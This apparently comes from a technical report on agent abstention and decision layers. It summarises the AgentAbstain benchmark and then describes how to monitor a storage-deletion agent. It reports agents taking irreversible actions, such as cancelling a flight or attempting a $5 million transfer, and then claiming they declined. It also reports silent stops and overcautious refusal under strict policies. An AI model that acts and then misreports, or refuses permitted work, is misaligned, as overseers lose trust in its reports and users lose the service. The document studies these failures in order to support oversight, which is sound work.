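Agents are rarely told how likely they are to be right. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work out for themselves when to hold back. It used 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as file systems, banking tools and travel booking. Each pair has one task in which the agent should act and a version with a single change that means it should not, such as a missing detail it needs, a failing tool or conflicting dates in two records.

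An agent passed a pair only if it acted in the first task and held back in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that ignores the content and acts at random can't expect to score more than 25%. For the 131 pairs that involved changing something, Liu and colleagues checked the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message. The other 132 pairs involved producing a report or an analysis, so a language model judged the message alone. A refusal and a clarifying question both counted as holding back, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent chose correctly between abstaining and asking.

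The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The two leaders had different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and held back in 65.4% of the others. Opus 4.7 acted correctly in 76.5% and held back in 79.0%. A single score would hide this difference from an operator, who may care far more about one kind of mistake.

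Agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. In their final messages, they declined 63% of the first kind of task and 62% of the second. On average, they did worst when evidence conflicted, passing 28% of pairs, and best when tools were missing, passing 67%.

The record of tool calls revealed failures that the final message would have hidden. These are the outcomes across all runs in which the agent should have held back:

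| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but did not say that it was declining | 17.8% |
| Acted, or delivered the report, without declining | 19.7% |
| Took the critical action and then declined | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but the most misleading, since the user sees a refusal after the harm is done. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. On tasks that would change something, GPT-5.1 made this mistake in 10.1% of the runs in which it should have held back. A decision layer that receives each command before it takes effect can stop the cancellation, but only if it also considers the rebooking instructions when it evaluates that command.

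An agent can also make a bad decision without causing harm. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account, and the transfers failed only because the balance was too low. Liu and colleagues call this *accidental safety*. A test of the storage agent should count an attempted deletion as a deletion, even if the simulated cloud provider rejects it.

For tasks where the problem appeared only while the agent was working, Liu and colleagues identified when it became visible. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already seen the problem and carried on. In 23% it never found the problem, and in 3% it acted before seeing it. Better use of what the agents had already seen would therefore have prevented more failures than more checking.

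The scores depend on more than the model. Opus 4.7 passed 64.1% of pairs when a different program ran it, so the apparent ceiling of 60% isn't a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues also added either one mild sentence, saying that the agent could ask or decline, or a strict policy written with knowledge of the test's categories:

| Model | Pairs passed, original instructions | Mild sentence | Strict policy |
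|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% |

The strict policy helped the two models that had acted too readily and harmed Opus 4.7, which was already cautious. Under it, Opus 4.7 held back in 92.9% of the tasks that called for restraint but acted correctly in only 56.4% of those that called for action. A signal detection analysis separates an agent's tendency to act from its ability to tell the two kinds of task apart. The policy improved both in the other two models, but in Opus 4.7 it changed the tendency and left the ability almost unchanged.

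Each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, because the test has only 263 pairs of tasks. The main results come from one run per task. When Liu and colleagues ran the whole test three times for two of the models, each model's score varied by about 3 points. The environments change only when the agent acts, whereas on a real system another user could attach the volume halfway through. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and the scores don't apply to their successors. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, correct actions rose from 75% to 87%, but correct abstentions fell from 70% to 61%. An operator should therefore rerun both halves of a paired test after every model update.

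### Whether the layer has to be Bayesian

An operator could write the utilities of the possible outcomes into the agent's instructions and let the language model decide. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that such systems perform worse without an explicit probability model. They expect an explicit probability model to matter more as tasks get longer and involve more tools, because uncertainty builds up and the sources of evidence become correlated.

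The two experiments show that instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but nobody can predict by how much without testing the model. The same strict policy raised one model's score by 23 points and lowered another's by 8. GPT-5-mini sometimes chose wrongly even when given the accuracy and the cost ratio. These results are good evidence for doing the final comparison in code, where a threshold of 0.996 means the same thing after a model update.

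It is weaker evidence for computing p by Bayes' rule. A classifier trained on past requests and then recalibrated could supply p to the same comparison. In Shaikh's handover simulation, a constant threshold did almost as well as the full calculation. An explicit layer can also work without probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when a specification, a verification or the authority to proceed is missing. No such layer would prevent the AgentAbstain failures by itself, because p falls only if some component detects that two records conflict. The strict policy apparently helped two of the models detect such conflicts.

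A learned policy maps what the agent has seen directly to an action. Reinforcement learning produces such policies by rewarding good results. The designer doesn't have to specify states, priors and likelihoods, and the policy can use patterns that nobody thought to include in an observation model. But harmful examples are scarce. At the storage case's limit, 1,000 unreviewed deletions contain only about four mistakes. An observation model has the same problem, but a designer can inspect its estimates and replace a poor one. A learned policy may also need retraining when prices change, unless the price is one of its inputs. The fine-tuned Qwen model took the price as an input, but it learned to imitate a written calculation and was tested on the same six cost ratios it was trained on. Its results are therefore little evidence about policies learned from rewards or about performance at new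 prices.

Worst-case control ignores p. If the layer chooses the action with the best worst outcome, it always abstains, because the worst results are 0 for abstaining, −2 for asking and −490 for deleting. If it minimises the largest possible regret, it always asks, because the largest regret is 2 for asking, 10 for abstaining and 490 for deleting. Both rules are defensible when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but evidence cannot change the choice under either rule. A milder version uses a range of probabilities. If p lies between 0.995 and 0.9995, deletion is worth at least 7.5 and asking at least 7.95, so the layer asks. This version does need probabilities, and its results resemble those of a harm cap with an upper bound.

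Papamarkou and colleagues argue that an explicit belief is most useful when the system has to decide whether more information is worth gathering, or when to abstain or escalate. The storage case fits this description, but neither experiment tested the argument because neither included a Bayesian layer.

A direct comparison would have to separate two questions: who estimates p, and who makes the choice. The simplest design has four arms:

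| | The model chooses | Code chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The model estimates p | Ordinary prompting, with prices stated | A threshold on the model's recalibrated estimate |
| An explicit posterior supplies p | The posterior appears in the instructions | The full decision layer |

If the two arms on the right did equally well, the benefit would come from the threshold in code and not from Bayes' rule. Further arms could test a learned policy, a classifier and a worst-case rule. Every arm should use the same model, tools, prices, labelled cases and budget for checks. Otherwise a layer with 1,000 past records might beat a prompt only because the prompt lacked them.

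The test should also include conditions where the methods are likely to differ. Papamarkou and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary the mix of tasks and the reliability of tools, include sources that repeat each other, and score calibration and costs as well as task success. Long tasks with several irreversible steps would test their claim most directly.

Such a comparison would need many requests. Suppose one method wrongly deletes 0.2% of the volumes it is asked to delete and another 0.1%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level would require about 23,500 requests per arm. If a tenth of the volumes are in use, these rates correspond to 2% and 1% of the volumes in use, and a test using only those volumes would need about 2,300 requests per arm. The researchers would still need unused volumes to measure how often each method asks or abstains unnecessarily.

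### Monitoring in use

The operator can first run the layer on live requests without letting its choices take effect. The owner still decides every case, and the layer records what it would have done. If there are 40 requests a day and the layer would delete in 60% of them, it takes about a month to collect 735 cases where it would delete. The owner should rule before seeing the layer's choice, to avoid being swayed by it. Someone should also check a sample of the owner's approvals, because if the owner approves 5% of harmful deletions, about 5% of the layer's mistakes will go unnoticed.

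A trial can't show how the agent will behave once its reports affect what it may do. The operator should therefore introduce real decisions in stages, starting with actions such as detaching test volumes, and compare the results with those of the trial.

Papamarkou and colleagues recommend logging beliefs and decisions so that people can inspect how the system behaves across tasks. For each storage request, the log should contain:

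- the evidence, with its source and time
- the posterior, and the versions of the model and the observation model that produced it
- the permitted actions, the utilities and the expected utility of each option
- the layer's choice, the reviewer's ruling and the tool calls that followed
- the true state, when someone finds out what it was

If the log stores the posterior for each case, the designer can replay old cases under new settings. For example, if the manager revises the loss from 490 to 980, the designer can count how many past deletions would have been escalated to the owner. The log should also include tool calls, because an agent may act and then report that it declined.

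Because abstentions leave no outcomes in the records, the operator should investigate a random sample of them each month. The layer should abstain only when p is below 0.20, so if 30 of 100 sampled volumes are unused (95% interval about 21% to 40%), it is abstaining too often. The audit should also look for requests that ended without a message. In AgentAbstain, these silent stops made up more than a sixth of the runs in which the agent should have held back, and an operator could easily mistake them for sound abstentions.

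The operator should decide in advance which results will trigger a response. Some suitable triggers for the storage agent are:

| Trigger | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The share of quiet logs in 500 requests leaves the range 67–79% | The records predict 73%, and chance rarely moves it this far | Label new cases and re-estimate the base rate and the observation model |
| Six or more wrong deletions when the posteriors predicted two | Chance alone would cause this less than 2% of the time | Send all deletions to the owner, then recalibrate |
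| A new model version, tool or kind of request | The old likelihood ratios may no longer apply | Return to trial running |
| A new price for a mistake or for asking | The thresholds are out of date, but p is not | Recompute the thresholds and replay the log |

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest checking calibration on a rolling basis and making the layer more cautious as soon as a check detects a change. The layer can give each new signal less weight, or abstain and escalate more often. After recalibrating the layer, the designer needs to test it on a new set of cases before it deletes anything without asking. For the 0.41% limit, this again requires about 735 test deletions without an error.
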